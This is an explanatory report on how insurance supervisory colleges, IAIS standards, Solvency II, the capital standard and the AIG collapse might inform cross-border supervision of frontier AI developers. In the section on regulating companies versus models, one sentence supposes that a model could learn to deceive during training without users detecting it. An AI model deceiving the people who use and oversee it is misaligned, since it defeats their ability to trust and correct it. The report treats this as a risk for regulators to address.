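# Supervisory colleges in insurance as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers across borders

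## Supervising a company that works in many countries

A supervisory college is a permanent forum of the public authorities that oversee one multinational company, both in the country where it has its head office and in other countries where it does business. One authority leads, and the members share information about the company and try to coordinate their supervision. Insurance and bank supervisors run colleges for large international insurers and banks because these companies can operate in dozens of countries, while each authority's legal powers mostly stop at its country's border. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also work across many countries, and a government that wants to oversee one of them faces the same limit on its legal powers.

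### What supervisors do

A supervisor watches particular companies continuously, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. This differs from rulemaking, in which a legislature decides in advance what every company must do and enforcement begins when a company breaks a rule. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, identifies two elements of supervision: strong powers to gather information, and discretion to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, observe meetings and question employees at any level. They may then use their judgement to offer informal guidance, require a change in some practice, delay a product launch or start formal enforcement.

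Wills traces this way of working to bank supervision. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills, describes how it works there. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies, and each team worked on no other bank. Large banks submit daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. The teams mainly judge whether a bank's own risk management is sound, and they examine the underlying data when a question is important or an answer looks misleading. Much of what they learn comes from conversation, in which they ask managers questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

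A drawback of giving supervisors discretion is that nobody can say exactly what good supervision would achieve. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, points out that the US Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make the banks, so someone can plausibly blame the supervisors after almost any bank failure. The difficulty is greater for AI because there is no agreed way to measure how safe a model is, whereas finance and nuclear power have widely accepted measures of risk. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* takes this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision over fixed rules. That seems right, but a supervisor without such a measure will also find it hard to justify an intervention, and several supervisors from different countries will find it even harder to agree on one.

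Wills lists other dangers. Supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that pays far better than the government does, companies may not know what will satisfy their supervisors, and hackers may target the secrets that supervisors hold. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore argues that supervision should be used only when necessary. This requires that no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, that the goal outweighs the risk of giving officials so much latitude, and that supervision can achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier AI developers qualify. But whether supervision can achieve its goal depends partly on how much of the company the supervisor can see.

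### A group that no supervisor sees whole

Most national supervisory powers apply to a legal entity, meaning a separately incorporated company, and a multinational group consists of many of them. The home supervisor is in the country where the group is headquartered. Host supervisors are in the countries where the group has subsidiaries, which are separate companies under local law, or branches, which are local offices of a company incorporated elsewhere.

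In an invented insurance group, the head company, in country A, owns three other companies and little else. Two are insurers, in countries B and C. Each insurer owes its policyholders 100 million and holds assets of 120 million, and this cushion of 20 million satisfies its host supervisor. The third, in country D, is a finance company without an insurance licence, so D's insurance supervisor does not oversee it. Each insurer has lent it 30 million and records the loan as a sound claim on a sister company. The finance company holds the 60 million in cash and earns fees by guaranteeing 500 million of mortgage bonds against loss.

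Then the bonds lose 12 per cent. The finance company pays out all 60 million it has and cannot repay its sister companies. Each insurer now has assets of 90 million and debts of 100 million.

Each host supervisor had read its own insurer's accounts correctly, but neither had access to the accounts in D, and the supervisor in B did not know that the insurer in C had made the same loan. Anyone who could combine the accounts of all four companies would have cancelled out the internal loans and found a group with 240 million in assets, 200 million owed to policyholders and guarantees on 500 million of bonds. A loss of 8 per cent on those bonds was enough to use up the 40 million left after paying policyholders.

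Consolidated supervision is oversight of the group as a whole, including the parts that no insurance or bank supervisor covers. The home supervisor usually takes this on and becomes the group-wide supervisor, or lead supervisor. It meets with the host supervisors in the supervisory college. It needs the hosts because they know the local companies and have the legal right to inspect their books, and the hosts need it to tell them about trouble elsewhere in the group.

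### From the Basel Concordat to the G20

Bank supervisors were early to put in writing which national authority should supervise what. The Basel Committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat, set out guidelines for cooperation between national authorities, and the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries agreed to it. The revised version, the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), added consolidated supervision and started from the principles that no foreign establishment of a bank should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate. The host supervisor is responsible for each local establishment as an individual institution, while the home supervisor is responsible for it as part of a worldwide group. The home supervisor is mainly responsible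 for a branch's solvency, because a branch cannot fail separately from its bank. Home and host supervisors share responsibility for a subsidiary's solvency. A host that considers the parent bank poorly supervised can forbid the establishment, if its law allows, or attach conditions. The GAO's *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, put this more strongly, stating that a country must satisfy itself about the parent country's supervision before a foreign bank does business within its borders.

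In the 1983 text, the committee also addressed the weak spot of the invented group. It warned that holding companies and non-bank companies could leave gaps in supervision, and asked the supervisors of sister banks in different countries to coordinate with the structure of the whole group in mind. None of this was binding. According to the Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992), members had promised to work towards the guidelines "according to the means available to them". Bank secrecy laws in some countries could still keep a home supervisor from getting the information it needed. The Concordat also created no standing body for any particular bank.

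The political push for supervisory colleges came during the financial crisis. On 15 November 2008, the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies met in Washington and issued the *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), which asked supervisors to work together to establish "supervisory colleges for all major cross-border financial institutions" by 31 March 2009. The leaders also wanted major global banks to meet regularly with their colleges to discuss their business and risks. The declaration described national regulators as the "first line of defense" and did not set up a world regulator. Some colleges already existed, including one for AIG, the American insurer that the US government had rescued two months before the meeting.

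### AI developers as cross-border companies

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a Delaware company with its head office in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its public share sale. But about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and about 47 per cent of its sales went through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Much of the computing it uses belongs to other companies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing.

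OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has passed one billion active users, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*. India has overtaken the United States as the country with the most weekly users, according to OpenAI's head in India, cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). OpenAI and the Indian group Tata are planning 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in India, which may grow to a gigawatt. OpenAI also has an office in New Delhi and plans to open others in Mumbai and Bengaluru, according to the same Chinese news report that describes the Tata project, 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026). In June it opened an office in Madrid, according to Euronews' *OpenAI opens Madrid office to speed up ChatGPT expansion* (2026).

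A frontier developer, like an insurer, has a home country and many host countries, but a host supervisor would probably learn less from the developer's local office than from an insurer's subsidiary. The subsidiary has its own capital and policyholders, and its books tell the host a good deal about them. A developer's foreign office may do little beyond selling and supporting a model that the parent trained elsewhere. With full access to that office, the host would learn who the customers are, but much less about how the parent trained the model, what the safety tests found, or how the parent uses models it has not released. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* predicts that the most serious future risks will come from this internal use, when developers apply their most advanced models to AI research.

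The danger in the invented insurer was in a side company that even the home supervisor might overlook, whereas much of the danger in an AI developer is probably at the head office. The home supervisor therefore matters more than it does in insurance, and if the home country does not supervise the developer at all, the host supervisors have little to exchange.

### The company, the model or the use

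A college also presupposes that governments oversee companies, but for AI they could instead regulate models above some technical threshold, or particular uses such as hiring and lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for regulating the company.

One argument against regulating individual models starts with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and, after a later amendment, cost more than $100 million. In the same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved through reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer rather than a much larger training run. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Operations are also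 hard to count, because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to produce synthetic training data. A law could instead cover models with dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to test for them.

Some risks come from how a developer runs its business, whichever models it builds. It may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet its staff or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Rules that target models or their use miss these risks. Rules on use also put duties on people who cannot carry them out, since a user can hardly detect that a model learned to deceive during training. Such rules can also cover a wide range of businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that under HB 1709, a Texas bill, a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan.

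Ball and Ramakrishnan use finance and insurance as models for regulating the AI developer rather than each model it builds. Products in those industries change fast, and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law mostly regulates the firm. Medicines don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so drug law regulates the medicine. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company could report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running, without anyone having to decide what counts as a new model. A supervisory college could use these reports more easily than a filing about a single release.

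A rule could use a test other than spending to decide which developers it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes triggers based on the developer, cost, the model and impact, such as the number of commercial users. Designs can also be mixed. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER bill in the US Congress selects developers by the computing power they use to train a model, then places duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this mixture a sensible intermediate step.

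The first objection the paper considers is that a developer might split its spending among several companies so that none crosses the threshold. The paper replies that courts and regulators have tools against this, such as the tests of common control in banking law, and that an attempt would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier firms. That reply is persuasive within one country but less so across several, because each authority would have the same problem as in the example of the invented insurer: it would have to find out what the sister companies abroad were spending.

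The more serious objection is that regulating only the largest developers misses everyone else. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a small company or a single user could do great harm without coming near the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but answer that oversight of the leading firms would still be necessary, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest. The insurance model offers little help here, because a small insurer that fails usually does limited damage, while the damage from a small AI developer may not be so limited. A college for one large developer could at most address the risks that involve that developer.

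Even within that limit, a college does several jobs. Its members exchange confidential information, assess the group together, divide the work between a lead supervisor and the others, and prepare for crises. Each job depends on things that insurance supervisors spent decades building, such as legal powers over the companies and protection for shared secrets. Which of these jobs could a college do in supervising a frontier AI developer, and under what conditions?

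## What the insurance rules require of a supervisory college

Most of the international rules on insurance colleges date from after the 2008 crisis. They come from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary association in Basel with members from more than 200 jurisdictions. It issued guidance on using colleges in 2009 and a longer paper on running them in 2014. In November 2019 it revised ICP 25, its core principle on cooperation between supervisors, and adopted ComFrame, a set of extra standards for the largest international insurance groups. The *Application Paper on Supervisory Colleges* (2021) updates the 2014 paper to reflect these changes.

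None of this is law. The IAIS has no power over insurers, and a national supervisor can follow its standards only as far as national law allows. ICP 25 contains standards, which describe what a supervisor does, and guidance on how to meet them. The paper on colleges adds advice and examples but no new requirements.

### Setting up a college

The supervisors who oversee parts of the same group first agree which of them will lead. Under the IAIS's *ICP 25 Supervisory Cooperation and Coordination*, they should start by considering the home supervisor of the group's head company. If other supervisors could also lead, they should look at where the head office is, because the board and senior managers probably meet there. If the registered head office doesn't really run the group, they should look at where the group does most of its business, takes its main decisions, underwrites its main risks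 or has its largest balance sheet. They should also compare their own resources, skills and legal powers. For the largest groups, under ComFrame, they should also consider which supervisor has direct powers over the head company.

These factors can conflict. In the previous section's invented group, the head company is in country A but does little except own the other companies. If the managers work in B, B's supervisor has a good case for leading, but it may have no power to give orders to a company in A. ICP 25 does not rank the factors. The General Insurance Association of Japan asked for a plainer rule, under which the home supervisor would lead unless another supervisor was more suitable. The IAIS refused because it wanted the guidance to stay flexible, according to its *Compiled Stakeholders’ Comments on Consultation on ICP 25 with resolutions*, which records comments on the draft from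 insurers and others, along with the IAIS's replies.

The lead supervisor then works with the others to identify the legal entities in the group, and asks the group for the information this requires. Together they decide which of these companies group-wide supervision will cover. The finance company in D belongs on the list even though no insurance supervisor oversees it. For the largest groups, the lead supervisor should explain at the first college meeting why it has left any company out. The supervisors should also recheck the list regularly, since a group can buy or set up a company at any time and the college can hardly assess risks in a company missing from the list.

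The IAIS (2024) defines an internationally active insurance group, or IAIG, by its geographic spread and size. The group must write premiums in at least three jurisdictions, with at least 10 per cent of its gross premiums coming from outside its home jurisdiction. It must also have at least $50 billion in total assets or $10 billion in gross premiums, on a three-year average. An insurer with $200 billion in assets is therefore not an IAIG if it earns 95 per cent of its premiums at home. A group with $12 billion in premiums spread evenly over four countries does qualify. In limited circumstances, the lead supervisor may overrule the result in either direction. A single company without subsidiaries can also be an IAIG if it operates abroad through branches.

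The public register listed 59 IAIGs in June 2026, according to the IAIS's *Newsletter June 2026* (2026). The association had just removed Resolution Life, which the Japanese group Nippon Life had bought.

Every IAIG must have a college. For other cross-border groups, the supervisors decide whether to set one up. They should consider it if, for instance, the group's foreign business is large, complex and risky, its failure could disturb the markets where it operates, or it has a big market share in more than one country. If they decide against a college, they should reconsider from time to time and whenever the group changes significantly. The invented group, with 240 million in assets, would be far below the IAIG thresholds, and its supervisors might have decided that a college was not worth the effort.

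The lead supervisor puts the arrangements into a written coordination agreement. It covers how information will flow, who will talk to the head company, when the supervisors will meet, how they will assess the group and how they will cooperate in a crisis.

The supervisors also choose the college's structure. An inclusive college brings all of them together, but its meetings are very large for a group with companies in forty countries. Some colleges therefore have tiers, such as a global college with regional colleges below it. Others have a core college of the supervisors whose local companies matter most to the group or to the local market. The IAIS advises keeping the wider college informed of what the smaller ones discuss.

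A supervisor's claim to membership depends on how risky its local company is and how large that company is relative to the group and the local market. Size in the local market matters most to small countries. A subsidiary may bring in 1 per cent of a group's premiums and still be the largest insurer in its country, so its failure would be a national problem even if the group lost little. The German insurers' association, the GDV, argued in the consultation that size in the local market should not count, but the IAIS kept the criterion.

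### Who may see confidential information

A supervisory college is of little use if its members can discuss only public information. But supervisors often have a legal duty to keep what they learn secret, and may share it only with someone who has a similar duty. The IAIS addresses this through its multilateral memorandum of understanding (MMoU). Before a supervisor can sign, the IAIS checks that the laws of the supervisor's country protect confidential information strictly enough, and any college can then rely on that check rather than repeat it.

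A supervisor that has not signed the MMoU can still join a college, but the other members must first assess its secrecy laws. It should then enter into a long-term agreement with them similar to the MMoU. The IAIS explained in the consultation that this assessment counts only in that college, so a supervisor might have to repeat the process for each group in which it has an interest. If a member's laws later change, the member should tell the lead supervisor, and the college may need to reassess it.

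A supervisor that fails the assessment does not normally become a member. By default, members may give it only public information, although it may still send them what it knows about the local company. This protects the members' confidential information but puts the host country at a disadvantage, because its supervisor has to rely on what the group chooses to publish, even though its policyholders depend on the group as much as anyone else's.

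The MMoU makes it lawful for supervisors to share information but does not require them to. The IAIS states that a supervisor shares information "at its sole discretion". By contrast, the guidance in ICP 25 lists what host supervisors should tell the lead supervisor, including changes in a company's board or business model, significant investments in other companies of the group, mis-selling, transfers of risk to unregulated companies and anything that could endanger the group. In the invented group, this list would have covered the 30 million that each insurer lent to the finance company. The lead supervisor would have received similar reports from B and C, and could have asked what the finance company in D was doing with the money.

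Several supervisors thought the draft list went too far. The IAIS's *Compiled Members’ Comments on Consultation on ICP 25 with resolutions* shows that Singapore's authority feared the lead supervisor would be "overwhelmed by the volume" of notices. Malaysia's central bank wanted the amount of sharing to depend on how much each supervisor's local company mattered to the group. Insurers' associations asked for sharing only on material or significant matters. The IAIS kept the list and pointed out that it covers only relevant information. This leaves each supervisor to judge what is relevant, which is hard to do from one country.

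### A year in the life of a college

The members of a college should exchange information all year round, not only at meetings. The lead supervisor drafts a workplan for the coming year with input from the members, who usually discuss it at a college meeting. The plan lists meetings, joint inspections, special topics and crisis preparations, and assigns each task to a member with a target date. It can be short if the insurance group is simple and raises no concerns among its supervisors.

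During the year, each supervisor assesses the risks of the company it oversees and tells the lead supervisor about any that could matter to the group. The members may also agree to exchange certain figures regularly, such as financial ratios. The lead supervisor uses this information to assess the whole group's capital, governance, concentrations of risk and transactions between its companies. The members discuss the assessment and try to reach a common view. For example, a host supervisor may know that a local subsidiary relies on a guarantee from the parent, and the lead supervisor can check whether the parent has given the same guarantee to others.

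An IAIG's college must meet at least once a year. Colleges for larger or more complex groups tend to meet more often, and some meet once in person and once online. Colleges can also call a meeting at short notice when something important happens to the group. The agenda for an IAIG's college should cover the group's governance, its risk management, its main risks and internal transactions, its financial position, and whether it has enough capital.

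The lead supervisor may invite the group's senior managers to part of the meeting. It tells them in advance what the college wants to discuss, and they present the state of the group and answer questions, for which the IAIS recommends leaving enough time. The managers can explain themselves to all the relevant supervisors at once, and each supervisor learns what worries the others. Having all the supervisors in the room probably also makes it harder for a group to give them different accounts of the same problem.

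The members can also inspect the group together. They might visit one company, or examine one function, such as internal audit, in several companies. For a difficult subject, they can form a team of experts from several authorities.

The meeting should end with conclusions about the group's risks and a list of actions. Afterwards the lead supervisor may send the group feedback, often in a letter, about the college's concerns and what the group could improve. At the end of the cycle the members evaluate how the college has worked, and the lead supervisor begins the next plan.

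This is much less contact than the Federal Reserve's dedicated teams have with the largest American banks. A college connects the national supervisors who carry out that kind of daily supervision, but doesn't replace their work. If one of them has too few staff or weak powers, the college will know less about that part of the group. Peer reviews, which a later section covers, give some evidence of how well colleges work in practice.

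### Preparing for a crisis

The lead supervisor of an internationally active insurance group must also set up a crisis management group. This group prepares for the insurer's recovery if it can still be saved, and otherwise for its resolution, which means closing it or breaking it up in an orderly way. The members should be the lead supervisor, the other relevant supervisors and, as far as possible, the resolution authorities. They need their own written agreement. If the college already includes all these authorities and its agreement covers recovery and resolution, it can also serve as the crisis management group.

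The group reviews the insurer's recovery plan and, if it needs one, its resolution plan, and asks whether anything would prevent an orderly failure. The first supervisor to learn of a crisis should tell the others at once. The lead supervisor then coordinates the collection and analysis of information. The supervisors should also share their plans for public statements, since an announcement in one country could start a run on the insurer in another.

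Insurance Europe, the association of European insurers, objected to making crisis management groups compulsory, especially for groups that already have a college. The IAIS kept the requirement for IAIGs. Singapore's authority pointed out that finance ministries and central banks usually don't belong to the college and may not have signed the MMoU, so the people who would have to pay for a rescue might be unable to see the information they needed. It suggested that each supervisor deal with the authorities in its own country. The IAIS replied only that early communication with those authorities is an important part of preparing for a crisis.

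The IAIS revised its standards on recovery and resolution in December 2024 and published two papers on how to apply them in July 2026 (IAIS, *Newsletter July–August 2026*, 2026). Not all national laws have caught up. An assessment of Australia, Bermuda, Italy, Singapore, South Africa and Spain found significant progress but persistent gaps in resolution planning and powers (Chaplin, Ryan and colleagues, *IAIS Publishes Report on Second Targeted Jurisdictional Assessment*, 2026).

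### Each supervisor keeps its own decisions

A college cannot give orders. The IAIS states in ICP 25 that cooperation does not imply "joint decision making authority" or any delegation of a supervisor's responsibilities. The coordination agreement is not legally binding. The lead supervisor should try to act with the others' agreement, but it has only the powers its own law gives it.

If a college had overseen the invented group, its members might have agreed that the finance company had guaranteed far too many bonds. The supervisor in A could then have told the head company to reduce the guarantees, if A's law allowed it. The supervisors in B and C could have forbidden their insurers to lend the finance company more money. But if C's supervisor had preferred to do nothing, the others could only have tried to persuade it.

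In the consultation, Poland's supervisor, the KNF, wanted ICP 25 to go further and state that the lead supervisor should consult the others when making decisions about the group and make sure they could understand those decisions. Polish law already required consultation. But FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, thought it went too far to say that the lead supervisor should engage the others in supervisory decisions, and wanted the text to make clear that a college has no binding authority. FINMA also doubted that collective decisions were legally possible.

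The IAIS gave FINMA more of what it wanted by limiting the lead supervisor's duty to "relevant" decisions and adding a sentence stating that decisions remain the responsibility of each supervisor. It answered Poland with the same sentence, and pointed to it again when the American Insurance Association asked whether other supervisors were bound by a lead supervisor's decision that they disagreed with.

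The strongest calls for firmer cooperation came from insurers. Swiss Re and Zurich, two large Swiss groups, called the draft's "should" too soft and proposed that supervisors be "urged" to cooperate. They warned that even the best recovery and resolution plans would be of little use if cooperation broke down in a crisis. The IAIS considered "should" appropriate. Insurers had reason to want firmer cooperation, because a large group saves effort when one supervisor speaks for all. The German association welcomed having a single channel through which a group reports to the lead supervisor. Supervisors had less reason to want a stronger college, because they answer to their own parliaments for their own policyholders.

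Supervisors can also avoid repeating the same work in every country by assessing another country's regime and relying on it if it is good enough. The European Union calls such a finding equivalence, and the IAIS calls it recognition. Under ICP 25, a supervisor that refuses recognition should explain which criteria the other regime did not meet and discuss how it could meet them. A supervisor that grants recognition should check periodically that the regime is still good enough.

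NAMIC, which represents US mutual insurers, objected to this part of the draft. It said that countries which make others change their laws to become equivalent were "completely out of line", and wanted the IAIS to prohibit the practice. Two industry bodies, the Institute of International Finance and the Geneva Association, asked how a supervisor could judge a regime for a market it had never worked in. That is a fair question, and ICP 25 does not resolve it. Each supervisor can choose its own process and criteria. The draft had mentioned a separate paper on recognition, but the IAIS acknowledged that no such paper existed.

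### Binding rules in Europe, state supervisors in America

The European Union goes further and makes colleges part of binding law through Solvency II, its 2009 directive on insurance supervision. The directive gives most tasks to the group supervisor, the EU's term for the lead supervisor, and the college helps carry them out. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, wanted to preserve this arrangement and asked the IAIS whether the lead supervisor could keep all of a college's functions under ICP 25. The IAIS said it could. BaFin also described the EU's approach to information as a "maximum" one, in which supervisors exchange everything they have, whether or not the recipients need it.

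Solvency II also provides for joint decisions in some cases, the best known being those on internal models. A large insurer may ask to calculate its required capital with its own model instead of the standard formula. When a group applies to use one model for itself and its insurers in several EU countries, the supervisors concerned have six months to reach a joint decision. During that time, any of them can refer a disagreement to the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). If EIOPA settles the matter, the group supervisor must follow its decision. If nobody refers the matter and the supervisors still cannot agree, the group supervisor decides alone and the others must apply its decision.

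The supervisors have a deadline, a rule for what happens if talks fail, and an EU authority, EIOPA, that can settle their disputes. Even a group supervisor that can decide alone has a reason to listen to the others, because any of them can take the case to EIOPA. But these arrangements depend on laws that every EU country has accepted. A supervisor in Japan or Brazil may belong to the same group's college, and EIOPA cannot settle a dispute with it.

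In the United States, the states are mainly responsible for supervising insurers. Each state supervises the insurers incorporated there, and when a group has insurers in several states, one of those states acts as the lead. A college for an American group may therefore include more than one American supervisor. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state supervisors' organisation, has drawn up a model law on insurance groups. The law allows a state's commissioner to take part in a college, but the commissioner gives up no authority to the college by doing so.

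Liberty Mutual, an American insurer, accepted that the location of the head office matters in choosing a lead supervisor, but argued that location gives a supervisor no authority over the group beyond what existing law provides. This is plainly right as a matter of law, and is why ComFrame's criteria include direct powers over the head company. In a college for a European group with American subsidiaries, the European supervisors can bind one another on some questions, while the American supervisors take part as they would in any other college.

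### A common measure of capital

Supervisors who discuss a group also need to measure its capital in the same way. An insurer's capital is its assets minus what it owes, and each country has had its own rules for valuing both and for deciding how much capital is enough. Two supervisors could therefore disagree about whether the same group was sound. The Insurance Capital Standard (ICS) is meant to give them "a common language" for such discussions, in the words of the IAIS's *Public consultation on development of ComFrame material for ICS supervisory reporting* (2025).

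The ICS has three parts, as Moonstone's *Global Insurance Capital Standard gets the nod* describes. The first sets out how to value assets and liabilities. The second determines which of the group's resources count as capital. The third is a standard method for calculating how much capital the group needs to survive a year so bad that it should occur only about once in 200 years. The ICS ratio is the group's capital divided by the capital it needs. If the ratio falls below 100 per cent, the group does not meet the requirement and its supervisor has grounds to step in.

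To see what this adds, suppose that a very bad year would cost each of the invented group's two insurers 15 million on its own insurance business, and would also cause a 10 per cent loss on the 500 million of bonds that the finance company guarantees. All amounts in the table are in millions.

| | Capital | Capital needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer in B | 20 | 15 | 133% |
| Insurer in C | 20 | 15 | 133% |
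| Finance company in D | 0 | no local requirement | none |
| Whole group | 40 | 80 | 50% |

Each insurer seems to its own supervisor to have ample capital, but the group has only half of what it needs. The actual standard requires less capital than this simple addition, because different kinds of loss seldom all occur in the same year. The result also depends on the estimated loss on the bonds. A supervisor who thought that mortgage bonds could lose no more than 1 per cent would have put the requirement at 35 million and the ratio at 114 per cent. A common standard makes supervisors use the same estimate, though that estimate may still be wrong.

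American supervisors and insurers resisted the ICS for years. Many called it a poor fit for US insurers (ThinkAdvisor, 2020), and US regulators argued that it would hurt American life and annuity insurers (ThinkAdvisor, *U.S. Makes Peace With International Insurance Capital Standards Group*, 2024). These insurers' obligations run for decades, so interest rate changes can greatly alter the present value of what they owe, and the valuation method matters more to them than to a car insurer.

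The United States developed its own approach, the aggregation method. It takes the figures that local rules already produce for each company, adjusts them to make them comparable and adds them up, whereas the ICS values the whole group afresh on a single basis. The aggregation method is cheaper and keeps national rules in place, but it is weak where a group includes a company like the one in D, for which local rules require no capital. If the calculation set that company's requirement at zero, the invented group's ratio would be 133 per cent. If it set the requirement at 50 million, the ratio would be 50 per cent, as under the ICS.

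In 2017 the IAIS agreed to let the United States develop this method while the association worked towards a single standard. In 2019 it promised to assess whether the method produced comparable outcomes, and by March 2023 it had settled the criteria. It designed them so that the American method would be neither ruled out from the start nor "given a free pass". Meanwhile, during a five-year trial of the ICS, ComFrame required each IAIG's college to discuss a summary of the group's ICS results, so that the IAIS could refine the standard.

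On 14 November 2024, the IAIS concluded that a US aggregation method "provides a basis for implementation of the ICS to produce comparable outcomes". It did not find the existing version of the method comparable, although much of the press reported that it had. Questions remained about how the method treats interest rate risk and whether it prompts supervisors to intervene early enough, and the United States committed to addressing both. IAIS members then adopted the ICS in Cape Town on 5 December 2024 (HSF Kramer, *IAIS adopts group capital standard*, 2024).

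Adoption did not put the ICS into any country's law, and in 2026 IAIS members were still at an early stage of writing it into their own. In late 2025 the IAIS approved a questionnaire for members to assess their own progress (*Newsletter November 2025*, IAIS, 2025). Toshiyuki Miyoshi, who chairs its executive committee, described this self-assessment as the task for 2026 (*Supervisory cooperation in a fragmented world*, Miyoshi, 2026). The rules on what insurers must report about their ICS results were out for consultation until February 2026. In June the IAIS was still working on how it would later assess each country, including how to treat the American approach.

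The NAIC set up a working group in early 2025 to implement the ICS through the aggregation method, as Mondaq's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026) explains. In March 2026 the group discussed recommendations on the issues the IAIS had raised, and the NAIC (2026) invited comments on a draft review until 11 May. The IAIS plans to begin its own detailed assessments in 2027, covering only countries that agree to take part. It will assess whether each country's version is at least as prudent as the ICS and leads supervisors to intervene at a similar point.

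## AIG, 2000 to 2008: how supervision failed although a college met

On 16 September 2008, the US government rescued American International Group (AIG), then the world's largest insurance organisation, with an $85 billion loan. AIG had over $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers in more than 130 countries, according to *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a review by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to examine the bailouts. AIG also had a group-wide supervisor and a supervisory college that met every year. Two of its businesses had drained its cash, and members of the college had found problems in both.

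### A trillion-dollar group and a small savings bank

AIG's lead supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, or thrifts. The United States had no federal insurance supervisor, but AIG owned a savings bank, which opened in 2000. By law, the OTS supervised any company that owned a savings bank, so it became responsible for AIG's parent company. Michael E. Finn, an OTS regional director, put the bank's assets at $1.1 billion in his testimony (*Statement of Michael E. Finn*, 2010). At the end of 2008, the bank made up about 0.14 per cent of the group.

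Other authorities supervised most of the rest. Peirce (2014), in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, counts more than 400 such authorities. Among the American states, Texas coordinated supervision of AIG's life insurers, Pennsylvania its property and casualty insurers, New York its personal insurance and Delaware its specialised lines. These lead states had no special legal authority over the other states, and nobody reviewed all the insurers together. About 85 per cent of AIG, measured by capital, was in companies that other authorities supervised or licensed, so the OTS relied heavily on their work.

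One company, AIG Financial Products, had no such authority supervising it. It dealt in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a bond. It did much of its business in London, and its parent guaranteed everything it owed. However, it owned a French bank, Banque AIG, which made France's bank supervisor, the Commission Bancaire, the coordinator for AIG's European operations.

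A European Union directive that took effect in 2005 required foreign financial conglomerates operating in Europe to have worldwide supervision as good as the EU's own. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) spent about two years persuading the French that its supervision of AIG qualified. The Commission Bancaire found it equivalent on 17 January 2007, after consulting France's insurance supervisor and Britain's Financial Services Authority, according to the agency's *OTS Receives EU Equivalency Designation for Supervision of AIG* (2007). An OTS official welcomed the prospect of supervision "with a minimum of regulatory overlap".

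The decision reduced overlap by exempting Financial Products from British and other European oversight, except where its business involved Banque AIG, but it gave the OTS no new powers. Banque AIG had passed its risks on to Financial Products through matching contracts, so French supervisors oversaw a bank that depended on a company they had largely agreed to leave to the Americans.

The OTS had promised the Europeans "continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries", according to *September 2008*, a chapter in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. But John Reich, a former OTS director, told the commission that he had not understood the agency's responsibilities under the directive.

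The OTS began holding annual college meetings in 2006, according to Finn, although Peirce dates the first to 2005. The meetings brought together foreign supervisors and American state insurance supervisors. AIG's managers gave presentations and answered questions, and then the supervisors met without them. The OTS also met privately with individual foreign supervisors to discuss risks in their countries. In format, this was close to the annual meeting that the IAIS now recommends.

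### Insuring mortgage bonds

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. Suppose a bank owns a bond worth $100 million and pays AIG a small yearly fee. If the borrower fails to pay, AIG covers the loss. The contract may also require AIG to hand over collateral, which is cash the bank holds as security, whenever the bond's market price falls. If the price drops to $70 million, the bank may be able to demand up to $30 million, even though the borrower hasn't missed a payment. It may be able to demand more if a rating agency lowers AIG's credit rating.

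At its peak in 2007, Financial Products had sold swaps on $527 billion of loans and bonds. The largest part, $379 billion, let European banks hold less capital and required little cash before the rescue. The damage came from swaps on about $78 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of mortgage bonds and other debts. The Congressional Oversight Panel traced the losses to 125 of the unit's roughly 44,000 contracts.

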